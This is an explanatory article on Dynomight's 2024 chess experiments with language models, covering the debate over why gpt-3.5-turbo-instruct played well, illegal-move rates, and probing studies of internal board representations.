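# Dynomight's language-model chess experiments: how they were received and what they were taken to show

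## The two posts and what they reported

In two blog posts from November 2024, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight described chess games between large language models (the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and Stockfish, a free chess engine. Dynomight set Stockfish to its weakest level, but nearly every model still lost badly. The exception was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, which won and kept winning when Dynomight made the engine stronger. Newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, did far worse.

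Readers found different results surprising, depending on what they already believed. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) starts from the view that chess against a language model is a daft idea, since the model has at most seen some chess-adjacent text. On that view, only the one winning model needed explaining. In *[Link] Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, a link post on the forum LessWrong, the poster knew of a 2023 report that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well, and had assumed ever since that base models (models trained only to predict text, before any training to follow instructions) were generally decent at chess. The poster was therefore surprised by how many of them failed.

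### How a text predictor plays chess

A language model takes in text and puts out text, so a game against one has to be played in written notation. The usual choice is PGN (Portable Game Notation), which records a game as a few header lines followed by numbered moves. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who ran his own chess tests, gives an example. The text starts with headers for a game between Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, including very high ratings, and stops after White's first move, "1. e4". The model predicts "e5", a standard reply. To get another move, Carlini feeds in the longer record, "1. e4 e5 2.", and asks for the next prediction. When the model plays against an engine, a small program reads the model's move, plays it on a real board, adds the engine's answer to the record and sends the whole text back to the model.

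The model never receives a picture of the board in this loop. It gets the history of the game and has to produce a move that fits. The program around it does not try out several continuations and compare them, as an engine does. Stockfish analyses millions of positions per second, and no human can compete with it at full strength. Carlini (2026), in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, ported a version of it to a 200 MHz desktop processor from the mid-1990s and estimated its rating at about 3300, compared with just under 2800 for Kasparov. Anyone using Stockfish to measure a weak player must therefore greatly reduce its strength.

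Those ratings are Elo ratings, which are calculated from game results. The standard formula turns a difference in rating into an expected score, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player who is d points ahead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 200 points gives about 75%, 400 gives about 90%, and 1000 gives 99.7%. Because the formula uses only differences, a rating has meaning only relative to a pool of opponents, and an 1800 from one pool may not represent the same strength as an 1800 from another.

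The type of model also matters. A completion model continues whatever text it receives, so an unfinished game record is a natural prompt. A chat model has been trained further to answer messages in a conversation, and users can reach it only in that format, so they send the game record in a message and the model replies with the next move. Despite its name, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is a completion model. It isn't a base model, however, because OpenAI had given it instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests.

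### The claim from 2023

Grant Slatton noticed the gap between the two types before Dynomight did. In a September 2023 thread on X, Slatton (2023) reported that the newly released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could play chess at around 1800 Elo. Slatton had earlier tried to build a chess bot on GPT-4, hoping for about 1000 Elo, but GPT-4 lost badly even to an engine that looked only one move ahead. Long prompts, descriptions of the board and requests to reason step by step made no difference. Slatton attributed this failure to the chat format's training and concluded that the "pure completion model succeeds".

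Slatton wrote a PGN-style prompt that imitated the record of a grandmaster game, let the model supply its own moves, and typed in Stockfish's replies by hand. The model "readily" beat Stockfish at Level 4 (1700 Elo, by Slatton's figures) and lost "respectably" at Level 5 (2000). It never attempted an illegal move in those games. One of the wins included an opening sacrifice and a checkmate by pawn and king.

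The 1800 figure is thus an estimate from a few hand-played games, and it falls between two engine levels whose own ratings are approximate. By the Elo formula, an 1800 player should score about 64% against a 1700 opponent and 24% against a 2000 opponent. Slatton's results are compatible with those percentages, so 1800 is plausible, but so few games would also be compatible with many other ratings. Another user soon replied in the thread with a much larger sample of 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and also estimated about 1800. In those games, 99.7% of the model's 8,000 moves were legal.

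Nobody had settled whether the result applied to completion models in general, to OpenAI's models, or only to this one. The obvious next step was a wider comparison across companies.

### The first post

Dynomight published *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* on 14 November 2024. It covered 13 models according to the LessWrong link post, although secondary accounts differ on the number. The models included small and large versions of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72b, Cohere's command-r-v01, a Google Gemma model, and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, GPT-4o and o1-mini. Dynomight used the same prompt for every model, telling it that it was a chess grandmaster and asking it to choose the next move in standard notation.

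Çıtak (2024), in *Apparently, LLMs are really bad at playing chess*, reports that Dynomight began with llama-3.2-3b, a 3-billion-parameter model that failed to protect its pieces and lost all 50 of its games against Stockfish's lowest setting. The far larger llama-3.1-70b did only slightly better, with or without instruction tuning, and the other open models (those whose weights anyone can download) followed the same pattern. OpenAI's chat models also struggled. Dynomight then tried gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which made winning moves game after game.

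Language models often propose illegal chess moves, so Dynomight needed a way to handle them. For the open models, Dynomight worked out the legal moves at each turn and used a "grammar", a constraint on the text a model can generate, to allow only those moves. OpenAI's service did not fully support grammars, so Dynomight gave its models up to ten tries to produce a legal move and picked one at random if they all failed. Some readers objected to this arrangement, but it means that the open models lost because they chose bad moves, not because they broke the rules. The random fallback could have worsened the results of an OpenAI model that often failed all ten tries, but going by the 2023 figures, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would almost never have needed it.

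A smaller finding was that the models played worse when the prompt ended in a space, according to Best of AI's *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* (2024), an aggregator's digest of the post. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and the Llama tokenizer tends to combine a space and the letter after it into a single token. If the prompt already ends in a space, the model has to begin its move with a bare letter, which breaks the pattern it has learned. Dynomight considered a remedy called token healing but chose a simpler one, changing the grammar to let the model generate the space or leave it out. This led a commenter on Dynomight's Substack page to ask whether a model would count as smart if it played excellent chess except when the spacing was wrong.

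Dynomight offered four theories and did not claim to know which was right. The first was that sufficiently large base models can play chess, but instruction tuning destroys the ability. However, there was no comparable gap between the base and chat versions in the other model families, which all played poorly. The theory therefore holds only if every open base model in the test was too small to have the ability, including one with 70 billion parameters.

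The second theory was that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had trained on more chess games. The third was a difference in architecture between companies' networks. The fourth was "competition" between kinds of data, in which a model trained on very varied text may play chess worse than its exposure to the game would suggest, unless chess makes up enough of the data.

Dynomight had cited several small transformers (the network design that language models share) as strong chess players. A reader looked them up and pointed out in the Substack comments that most of them take the current board position and sort possible moves into classes, rather than continuing a text. Dynomight accepted the correction and pointed to other experiments in which small, more or less ordinary language models seemed to reach decent play. If those results hold up, neither great size nor a special architecture is necessary for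 decent play, and the second theory becomes more plausible relative to the first and third.

In the press, Hackaday and Çıtak both credited instruction tuning for the success of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Hackaday said such models handle instruction-based queries better, but both seem to have been persuaded mainly by the word "instruct" in the model's name. Their explanation is nearly the opposite of Dynomight's first theory, and the experiment gives it little support, since the instruction-tuned Llama and GPT-4o, which was also extensively trained to follow instructions, both lost.

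### The second post

Within the week, Dynomight updated the first post to announce a likely explanation, teasing readers that "NO ONE has hit on the correct explanation". By then commenters had suggested explanations including a concealed chess engine, training on millions of games, and the way tokenizers split text. The follow-up, *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, appeared on 21 November 2024.

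In the second post, Dynomight tested whether a chat model could play better with a different prompt. He tried many versions, mainly on GPT-4o. In a commentary with the same title as the post, *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) identifies two changes as having the biggest effect.

One method Dynomight tried was to put three worked examples in the prompt, each pairing an input with the right output. GPT-4o's play improved greatly. Three examples can show a model what sort of answer the user wants, but they are too few to teach it chess. The improvement is therefore hard to explain unless GPT-4o already had a good deal of chess ability that a plain request had not brought out.

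The other change, which Dynomight called regurgitation, was to make the model repeat the whole game so far before giving its next move. If the record is "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", the model writes "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6" instead of just "Nc6", and the program around it keeps only the last move. Willison describes this as a way to help the model reconstruct the state of the game. A simpler interpretation is that it puts the model in nearly the same position as a completion model, because the text just before the new move is an unbroken game record that the model wrote itself.

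Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, which means further training the model on sample games. Best of AI's *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (2024), the same aggregator's digest of the second post, lists regurgitation and examples as improvements, but lists fine-tuning as one only when the prompt contained no examples, so the gains evidently did not just add up. Willison found the fine-tuning results less convincing than the prompting ones. They are also open to the doubt that training on chess games might add skill as well as uncover it. Someone replying on the Substack page took a public message from an OpenAI employee to show that about 100 fine-tuning examples had lifted GPT-3.5 in chat form to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. That earlier result is less open to this doubt, because 100 examples contain very little chess.

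Dynomight found that listing the legal moves in the prompt made the model play worse, although the list would seem to save it work and prevent errors. This is consistent with Slatton's experience with GPT-4, where board descriptions and long instructions had not helped, and with another user's advice to Slatton in 2023 to leave all that out and "stay close to a pure list of moves". On this view, any extra material makes the prompt less like the game records in the model's training data. Dynomight compared prompting to programming with an obscure tool that has no specification, where a call occasionally does something amazing if every argument is "tweaked just the right way".

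With the best prompts, GPT-4o played chess nearly as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Willison calls the results "almost as good", and Best of AI notes that none of the methods quite matched the older model.

Dynomight's final explanation is that OpenAI trains its base models on more or better chess games than the makers of open models use, and that the chat format hides much of the resulting skill. The first part explains why the open models are all terrible, and the second explains why GPT-4o looked so weak in the first post. Like the second of the original theories, this explanation emphasizes data, but it applies to OpenAI's models generally rather than to one model. It also softens the first theory, since the ability came back after three examples and so had not been destroyed.

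The part of the explanation about the prompt has better support than the part about training data. Dynomight tested the prompt's effect directly, by changing the prompt and watching the results change. The part about training data is an inference from which companies' models could play, though OpenAI had said in a 2023 paper that GPT-4's training data included chess games. The explanation also implies that OpenAI's recent base models would be excellent at chess if one could use them for plain completion. Outsiders could not test this because OpenAI offered those models only in chat form. Willison notes that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was the last completion model OpenAI still made available.

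## Why did one model play well? Hidden engine, special training or ordinary learning

The first post drew a large response on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where its main thread reached 696 points. Many commenters favoured a fifth theory over Dynomight's four, that OpenAI had done something special for chess. One user, swiftcoder, suggested that OpenAI had decided chess was a benchmark worth winning and had built a special case into gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. In swiftcoder's view, OpenAI left the special case out of later models because chess was no longer getting sustained press coverage.

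The suspicion was understandable, because the one model that played well was closed and OpenAI had published little about how it was made. But "special case" can mean several things, and people in the thread were often arguing about different claims. One user took swiftcoder to mean that the model used a chess engine to play its games. Another objected that this was a completely different claim and would be a scandal if true. A third, dmurray, usefully asked whether OpenAI had trained chess into the network or was running a copy of Stockfish on the same servers.

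### A hidden chess engine

The hidden-engine theory is that software at OpenAI recognised a game record, passed it to a chess engine and returned the engine's move as if the model had written it. This would be easy to build, because there are only a few standard chess notations, good engines are free, and OpenAI was already letting its models call outside tools. A hidden engine would also explain why the skill appeared suddenly in one model and was missing from the next.

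An obvious objection to the hidden-engine theory is that even modest engines are far stronger than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was. The most detailed defence in the thread came from the user aithrowawaycomm, who imagined that OpenAI's leaders had expected GPT-4 to play competent chess. In this scenario, they released a smaller model with a deliberately mediocre engine inside to quiet sceptics in the meantime. GPT-4 then turned out to be bad at chess, and removing the engine from the older model would have raised awkward questions. The user admitted that this was convoluted and depended on conjecture. Another user, bubblyworld, said it required OpenAI to have spent money on the feature, chosen a terrible engine to avoid getting caught, and then dropped the feature everywhere else.

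Samatman improved the argument in a reply to bubblyworld, pointing out that anyone hiding an engine would also have weakened it, because a language model that suddenly played like Stockfish would have looked suspicious. A middling rating is therefore hardly evidence against a hidden engine. The case for one depends on how likely OpenAI was to hide an engine and whether an engine would explain the rest of the model's behaviour. Samatman thought it unlikely that OpenAI had hidden one.

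Dynomight also argued against a hidden engine, in a second post that replied to the "many, many people" who had proposed one. According to a summary by the Hacker News user derefr, the reply was that such an arrangement would be fragile and everyone in the company would know about it. The company would have had to keep the secret for more than a year, for the sake of a minor product.

A user called tedsanders, who claimed to have worked at OpenAI for three years, wrote in the main Hacker News thread that the result was repeatable and that "OpenAI isn't cheating". This user had been among the first people to play chess against the GPT-4 base model and was amazed at how well it played. A commenter elsewhere on Hacker News claimed to be absolutely certain that the model made no outside call, but wrote as an outsider and was reasoning from OpenAI's incentives. The commenter argued that the model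 existed mainly to give customers with software built for older completion models something to move to, and that OpenAI normally announced its special mechanisms. That argument is sensible, but the statement from tedsanders is better evidence, although it comes from someone with an interest in the company's reputation.

### Training aimed at chess

Dmurray's other possibility was that OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to play chess. The general case for this is strong. The user codeflo argued that people should assume developers train for any published benchmark, just as compiler makers have long tuned their compilers for well-known test programs.

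The evidence offered for chess training was weaker. The user vimbtw replied to swiftcoder, "This is exactly it", and pointed to the change that had added chess tests to OpenAI's public evaluation code. But an evaluation only gives a finished model a question, compares its answer with the expected one and records a score, without changing the network. The tests show that somebody wanted to measure chess ability. They might have given OpenAI a reason to train for it, but that reason would have applied equally to GPT-4o, which did badly in Dynomight's first post.

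Another commenter, on Dynomight's Substack page, said that an OpenAI employee had been fine-tuning a model on chess in public, and that the obvious next step would have been to add those examples to the company's instruction-tuning data. But the employee's message dates from January 2024, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was already playing well in September 2023. A Hackaday reader asserted that OpenAI had trained this specific model on millions of games above some rating threshold, but could not find a source.

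### A chess add-on

derefr thought Dynomight's rebuttal had missed a possibility between these two. Perhaps the model, on recognising chess notation, switched to a second language model trained mostly on chess, or activated a chess LoRA. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the main network unchanged, and that they can switch on or off.

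This explanation has some advantages over the hidden-engine one. A language model would still be choosing the moves, so it would make sense that the wording of the prompt affected its play. A separate chess component would also be protected from later training on other subjects, which can overwrite what a network has learned. OpenAI would also have a motive other than deception. Language models were bad at chess, so chess would be a convenient way to check whether a system for activating add-ons was working. Everyone at the company could have known about that system without knowing that one of its test components played chess.

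Someone replied that OpenAI had no reason to go to all this trouble, and that it was well established that chat training can damage a text predictor's abilities. derefr disputed only that Dynomight had addressed the proposal, not that it was probably wrong. derefr also raised what seems to be the best objection to it, which is that if OpenAI had built automatic switching between add-ons, we would expect to see it in newer models.

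### What Carlini's tests rule out

Most of this argument was about motives, although evidence about how the model played had been available for over a year. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to a bot on the chess site Lichess within days of the model's release, so that anyone could play it. Carlini, a casual player, lost to it. A colleague won after the model reached a strong position and then sacrificed a rook for an attack that looked threatening but didn't work. The model played at least a few thousand moves, many in positions that had never appeared online, and none were illegal.

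It came nearest in a game where the colleague castled kingside, which PGN writes as "O-O". Carlini's program sent the record up to that point with no space at the end, and the model continued with "-O", turning the opponent's move into "O-O-O" (castling queenside) instead of making its own. This error is natural for a program that continues text, but impossible for a chess engine that is given a position and asked for Black's reply.

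Carlini also tried the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king out on the second move. The move is terrible, and Black can exploit it simply by developing pieces. Although the prompt still named Kasparov and Carlsen as the players, the model brought out its own king, one of the worst possible replies. Carlini's explanation is that people who play the Bongcloud are usually joking, and their opponents often join in, as Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura once did. The model was predicting how such a game would continue, whereas even a weak engine is designed to win.

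The puzzle test was more systematic. Lichess publishes about 3.5 million puzzles taken from real games, but it gives only the position, and the model needed the full game record. Carlini therefore matched puzzles to a sample of about 0.1% of Lichess games, which gave him several thousand usable puzzles. The model passed a puzzle only if it got every move right. It solved one rated 2600 with a queen capture that looks losing, but failed some trivial ones, including one where it only had to push a pawn. We can't infer much about a hidden engine from this unevenness, because developers often weaken engines by making them blunder at random.

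The last test is much harder to explain if the model was using an engine. Many sequences of moves can lead to the same position. Carlini used the program proofgame to find legal but absurd sequences that led to the puzzle positions, in which players threw away queens for no reason, and gave the model those histories instead of the real ones. The model's success rate fell by about half.

The two cases are the same problem to an ordinary engine, which works from the current position and a few facts about the past that affect the rules: whether each side may still castle, whether a pawn can capture en passant, and how often positions have repeated. It doesn't use information about how a queen was lost twenty moves earlier. Carlini knew of no other chess program that depended on history in this way, and offered two explanations. The model might have inferred from the silly moves that the players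 were weak, and predicted weak moves to match. Or the strange sequence might have disrupted whatever internal record it kept of the board. In either case, the failure would be that of a system working from the text of the game.

Defenders of the engine theory had answers to some of these objections. In the Hacker News thread, og_kalu gave five reasons against an engine, including that the model's play depended on earlier moves and that it occasionally made illegal moves, about 5 in 8,205. (The 2023 figure of 99.7% legal moves implies more, around 24 in 8,000, but an engine would make none.) Aithrowawaycomm replied that a model with access to a tool doesn't always use it, so the illegal moves might have come when the model didn't call the engine. OpenAI might also have built its own neural engine, trained on human games, whose play could depend on earlier moves.

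The first answer could be extended to cover Carlini's results. If absurd games fail to trigger the engine, the language model has to play them alone, and plays them worse. But the engine would also have to fail to trigger after two moves of the Bongcloud, and when the record ends in a castling move. Accepting the second answer means giving up most of the original claim, because a network that learned from human games, responds to the whole history and plays along with jokes is doing much the same thing as a language model trained on chess.

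The tests also narrow down what special training could have taken place. Dmurray had suggested reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for good results. A model that had learned to win this way should not answer the Bongcloud with a second Bongcloud. Extra training on records of human games remains possible, as does derefr's add-on if its developers trained it on such records. Carlini's results don't distinguish either of these from ordinary training on text that happened to include a lot of chess, because in all three cases the model learns to predict what players do next.

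### Chess games in the training data

Carlini could only guess what was in the text. He supposed that most games people post online are good ones, so predicting the next move usually means predicting a decent move. Three months later OpenAI published more definite information about a different model, GPT-4. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied whether weak models could supervise stronger ones, using chess puzzles as one of the tasks. According to an appendix, OpenAI included games in PGN in GPT-4's pretraining data (the text it learned from before any instruction tuning), but only games with players of Elo 1800 or higher.

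This makes the distinction between special training and ordinary learning less clear, because a rating filter means someone at OpenAI chose to include chess and decided which games were good enough. In that sense swiftcoder's suspicion was partly right about GPT-4, though the model still learned from those games the same way it learned from everything else.

The same paper has evidence that such learning works. Burns and colleagues gave base models from the GPT-4 family a list of moves leading up to a puzzle and checked whether they produced the correct first move. Even before fine-tuning on puzzles, the models provided what Burns and colleagues call a strong baseline, and larger models did better. These models had no chat training, and the games in their pretraining data contained the moves people had played, which weren't always the best ones.

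The paper does not say that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had the same data, so extending its statement about GPT-4 to that model is an inference. According to a footnote, the series of models in the study shares GPT-4's pretraining dataset but does not include GPT-3.5. In the Hacker News thread, the user leogao (Leo Gao is one of the paper's authors) repeated the statement about GPT-4 and added, "I can't comment on any other models." Adam Karvonen, a researcher who trained small language models on chess, guessed from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's ability that its dataset had included a similar collection. Willison applied the paper's statement more broadly, to explain why only OpenAI's models had shown any talent for chess by November 2024.

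The inference is reasonable, since the same company made both models and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came out about six months after GPT-4. The Hackaday reader's unsourced story about a rating threshold might be a garbled version of the GPT-4 statement. The match between the 1800 cutoff and the model's estimated strength of 1800 is less significant than it looks, because the cutoff is the minimum rating for games in the data, not the average, and the two numbers come from different rating pools.

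The amount of chess in OpenAI's training data is also unknown. A LessWrong commenter on a post in *Rauno's Shortform* thought, without giving a source, that perhaps 1–4% of the documents were chess games. Because game records are short, their share of the total text would be smaller.

### Later attempts to train language models on chess

If the data explanation is right, other people should be able to produce a decent player by training a language model on chess. A Hacker News commenter objected that this had already failed with Llama, but did not respond to a request for the results. ChessLLM, a language model fine-tuned to play full games, was a later and better test. It reached 1788 Elo against Stockfish in 2025, almost exactly the same as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and training on long games instead of short ones raised its rating by 350 points. Both the amount and the kind of data evidently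 matter.

The resemblance is limited, because ChessLLM learned to choose the best move from a FEN, a one-line description of the current position, rather than from the history of the game. It also reached 1788 only when its developers let it make ten attempts at a move. ChessLLM shows that supervised training on chess text can get a language model to this level without a hidden engine, but not that general pretraining did so at OpenAI.

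According to the survey of earlier work in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), networks trained from the start to predict chess moves acquired substantial skill, while fine-tuning general-purpose language models was much harder and gave only modest strength. That makes a late burst of chess training a less natural explanation for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's play than games in its pretraining data. Late training is still possible, because the model's rating of 1800 may count as modest by the standards of 2026.

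Their own system, QUEEN, is an openly built example of a language model with a chess component attached. Bhaskar and colleagues took a general model with 3 billion parameters and little or no chess training, and connected it to Leela, a chess network that plays at a near-superhuman level without searching ahead. They trained the connection on questions about positions, such as which pieces stand on a given file. Then they had the system analyse the positions after its most promising moves, combine the results into an explanation and learn from that explanation. Over seven rounds its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the 2730 of a median grandmaster in Lichess blitz games.

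So a hybrid roughly like the one some commenters imagined is feasible and can be very strong. But Leela receives the position as a FEN, which contains almost none of the game's history, so Carlini's absurd move sequences would give it practically the same input as sensible ones leading to the same position. If OpenAI had attached a component like this in 2023, the drop in puzzle performance with the absurd sequences would be hard to explain.

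Bhaskar and colleagues also rate two current general models, GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071 and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro at 2201. Willison's observation that only OpenAI's models could play chess was true when he made it but no longer is. These ratings are little evidence about the older model, because the new ones differ from it in far more than their chess data.

### What data does not explain

Dynomight recognised in the second post that data can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's chat models played badly too. GPT-4 lost badly in Slatton's tests, even though it is the only model that OpenAI has confirmed was trained on a filtered collection of chess games.

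Instruction tuning, which Hackaday credited for the difference, doesn't explain why gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well and gpt-3.5-turbo didn't. Hackaday traced the "instruct" in the older model's name to InstructGPT, a version of GPT that OpenAI fine-tuned with human feedback. But it also noted that OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with human feedback as well. If that tuning produced good chess, gpt-3.5-turbo should have played well too.

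The results from 2023 support the same conclusion. The prompts that worked for Slatton and Carlini contained no instructions, and OpenAI's base models solved puzzles without any instruction tuning. Instruction tuning may have done little harm to the older model's chess, but there is no sign that it was the source of the skill.

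## Does good play show that a model tracks the board?

In the second post, Dynomight mentioned that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct rarely suggested illegal moves, even late in a game, and added that this "requires 'understanding' chess". Hacker News users spent much of their thread on the post arguing about that remark, partly over what "understanding" means. One user, throw310822, said that people discussing language models use "understand" as shorthand for having a model of the world beyond the relations between words. For chess, researchers can test whether the network keeps an internal record of where the pieces stand (a board model) or only picks moves that usually follow moves like those already played.

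A game record lists the moves but doesn't show the position after each one. The move "Nf3" means that a knight goes to the square f3. Whether it is legal depends on where the earlier moves left the knights, what is on f3, and whether moving the knight would expose its own king to check. A program that plays legally for 50 moves therefore seems to need some way of tracking the pieces.

### What an illegal move proves

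The user photonthug argued that understanding a system of fixed rules means applying all of them correctly every time, so "one illegal move is a deal breaker". snowwrestler thought it was crazy to say that these systems understand chess when some of them failed ten times in a row to produce a legal move and a random move had to be substituted, and added that a person rated 1800 would essentially never fail on the first try. A third commenter complained that Dynomight gave no figures for illegal moves, and compared this to calling a model an expert doctor after filtering out its incorrect medical advice.

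og_kalu replied to snowwrestler that Dynomight had applied the ten-try rule to several models, some of which couldn't reliably produce legal moves, whereas gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct very rarely broke the rules. Someone else objected to the doctor comparison because a simple script can remove illegal moves, but no script can remove bad medical advice. Dynomight's filter also left legal blunders in the results.

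Extra tries help a weak model produce legal moves, but they don't make it a good player. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested RedPajama, a general model with 3 billion parameters, on checkmate puzzles. It produced a legal move in 19% of positions with one try and in 51% with ten. It found a best move in 1% of positions with one try and in 2% when any of ten tries could count. Retries alone could not have produced the winning play that Dynomight saw.

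Photonthug's standard is also stricter than the ordinary meaning of "understand". Certhas pointed out that people say Magnus Carlsen understands chess better than they do, although they know the rules too, and that even grandmasters occasionally make illegal moves. Players in the thread disagreed about how often players attempt illegal moves. One had never seen anyone over the age of eight try one at the many rated tournaments they had been to, while another, rated 1450, remembered three attempts in around 300 slow games.

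Several users compared the model to a blindfold player, who hears the moves but never sees the board. This is a fair reply to anyone comparing the model with a person looking at a real board. Unlike a blindfold player, though, the model doesn't have to remember the moves, because the whole record stays in its input. The comparison makes occasional errors weaker evidence against the model tracking the board, but it doesn't show that the model tracks it.

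### How often the model broke the rules

A year before the argument, Acher (2023) measured illegal moves in *Debunking the Chessboard*, using 878 games and a budget of $100. In 439 of them, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played Stockfish at levels with estimated ratings from about 1300 to 2000. Acher gave the model no second tries. Acher estimated the model's rating by taking the average rating of its opponents and adding a correction for its score, from a table published by FIDE, the international chess federation.

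Acher estimated the model's rating at 1743 Elo in games with only legal moves, and 1696 when every illegal output counted as a loss. A Hacker News commenter had wondered what the rating would be under FIDE's rule that a second illegal move loses the game. Acher's rule was stricter, but it lowered the rating by only about 50 points. The model did better at temperature 0, where it picks the most likely continuation instead of sampling, and Acher settled on a rating of 1750, give or take 50.

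The model produced an illegal output in 70 of the 439 games, or 16%, but those 70 outputs made up only 0.3% of its 23,066 moves. An illegal output ended the game. Games averaged about 52 moves, so a 0.3% risk per move gives a 1 − 0.997^52, or roughly 15%, chance of at least one illegal output in a game.

Most of these outputs weren't chess moves. In 53 of the games, the model wrote "1-0" (the notation for a White win) or the start of it, nearly always when it was playing Black. Acher had Stockfish analyse 48 of these positions. White had a forced checkmate in 19 and a clear advantage in 25, and four were unclear. The model could be described as resigning or as just completing a text. The header in Acher's prompt already gave the result as "1-0", so it was natural for the record to end that way, but the header couldn't have indicated when White was winning.

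Other errors included pawn promotions that didn't name the new piece and the opening bracket of a comment. Excluding all these errors, Acher found illegal moves in 1.4% of games. Most involved moving a pinned piece, which would expose the king to capture, or jumping one piece over another. The 1.4% rate is close to the 1% rate that the 1450-rated player remembered, though people in those games could see the board.

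The sceptics' complaint fits the chat models much better. GPT-4 produced illegal outputs in 30 of 94 games against Stockfish, and gpt-3.5-turbo did so in 28 of 30. Nearly all of GPT-4's illegal outputs were real chess moves that the position didn't allow.

Og_kalu's count of 5 illegal moves in 8,205 probably comes from the large sample of games in Slatton's thread, although the thread's legal-move rate implies several times as many. Acher's results suggest how both figures could be right. His illegal-move rate of 0.3% falls to 0.09% without the "1-0" outputs and to about 0.03% if only real chess errors count. Five in 8,205 is 0.06%, so the lower count may leave out resignations.

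Acher also started 73 games with ten random moves to take the model away from familiar openings, and only two of the games contained an illegal move. This makes it very unlikely that the model was copying remembered games. But as another Hacker News commenter argued, the moves alone can't show whether a model works out what is legal or has only learned very good heuristics. Finding out would require looking inside the network.

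### Reading the board from a small network

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small GPT-style models on 16 million human games from Lichess. The smaller had 25 million parameters in 8 layers, and the larger had 50 million in 16 layers. Each model received game records one character at a time and learned to predict the next character. Karvonen never gave them the rules or a picture of the board.

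About 99.6% of the smaller model's moves and 99.8% of the larger model's were legal. Against Stockfish's lowest level, which Karvonen rated at about 1300, the smaller model scored 46% and the larger one 64%. The best model eventually reached about 1500. Karvonen had the training data, so he could check for copying. In a random sample of 100 games, every game had diverged from those in the training data by the tenth turn.

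The main tool for looking inside was the linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. After each layer, these models hold 512 such numbers. For every square on the board, Karvonen trained a separate probe to sort those numbers into 13 classes: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. The probe multiplies the activations by a table of learned weights and turns the results into probabilities:

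P = softmax(A · W)

Here A is the list of 512 activations, W is a 512 × 13 table, and softmax turns the 13 outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games that the models had not seen, then tested them on another 10,000. Karvonen used separate probes for White's moves and Black's, because earlier work on the board game Othello had found that a network represents pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

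A linear probe can do very little calculation, and the position isn't a linear function of the text, so if the probe can read the position, the network must have done most of the calculation. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly for the larger model and 99.1% for the smaller one. Karvonen also trained probes on networks with random weights, and these classified only about 75% correctly. That much is easy to get, partly because many squares are nearly always empty, but the last 25 points are harder.

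### Whole boards and edited boards

In an earlier write-up, Karvonen had given the accuracy as 99.2%. A LessWrong reader objected that this was consistent with getting only half of all positions entirely right, and asked whether Karvonen had checked. The reader was right that this was possible. A board has 64 squares, so an error rate of 0.8% means an average of about 0.51 wrong squares per board. If each error fell on a different board, only 49% of boards would be perfect. If errors were independent, about 60% would be perfect (0.992^64). On the same assumption, the paper's best figure of 99.6% would mean about 77% were perfect.

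Errors probably aren't independent. If the probe puts a bishop on the wrong square, it gets two squares wrong, so the same number of errors would affect fewer boards. A probe can also be wrong when the network represents the position correctly. Still, a large minority of the boards the probes read may have contained a mistake. Even so, 99.8% of moves could be legal, because most mistakes about one square don't affect whether the chosen move is legal.

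Probes might find information that the network doesn't use. Karvonen tested this by editing the model's internal representation of the board. He identified the piece the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations, leaving the game record unchanged. If the model used this representation to choose moves, it should then play as if the pawn were gone.

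Karvonen made this edit in 5,000 positions and sampled five moves in each. Without the edit, only about 41% of the moves were legal on a board missing the piece, mostly because the model kept moving that piece. With the edit, 92% were legal for the larger model and 90% for the smaller one. This is much stronger evidence than the probes' accuracy, because it shows that changing the internal board changes the moves. However, the edits were crude and also blurred the positions of other pawns, and Karvonen couldn't say whether the larger model's remaining 8% of illegal moves came from his method or from a poor board model.

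### The skill vector

The models had to predict the moves of weak players as well as strong ones. Karvonen therefore looked inside them for an estimate of the players' skill by training a probe to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time for the larger model, compared with 69.3% for a network with random weights.

When Karvonen began games with 20 random moves, the larger model's score against Stockfish's lowest level fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. The skill probe helped to explain this drop, which had looked like evidence of shallow learning. It classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill, so perhaps the model could still follow the position and was predicting the bad moves that bad players would make next.

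To test this, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 high-skill games and 2,000 low-skill games. The difference between the two averages is a skill vector, which he could add to the activations to push the model toward stronger play. Adding it raised the score after random openings from 16.7% to 43.2%. In normal games, adding it raised the score only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the score to 11.9%.

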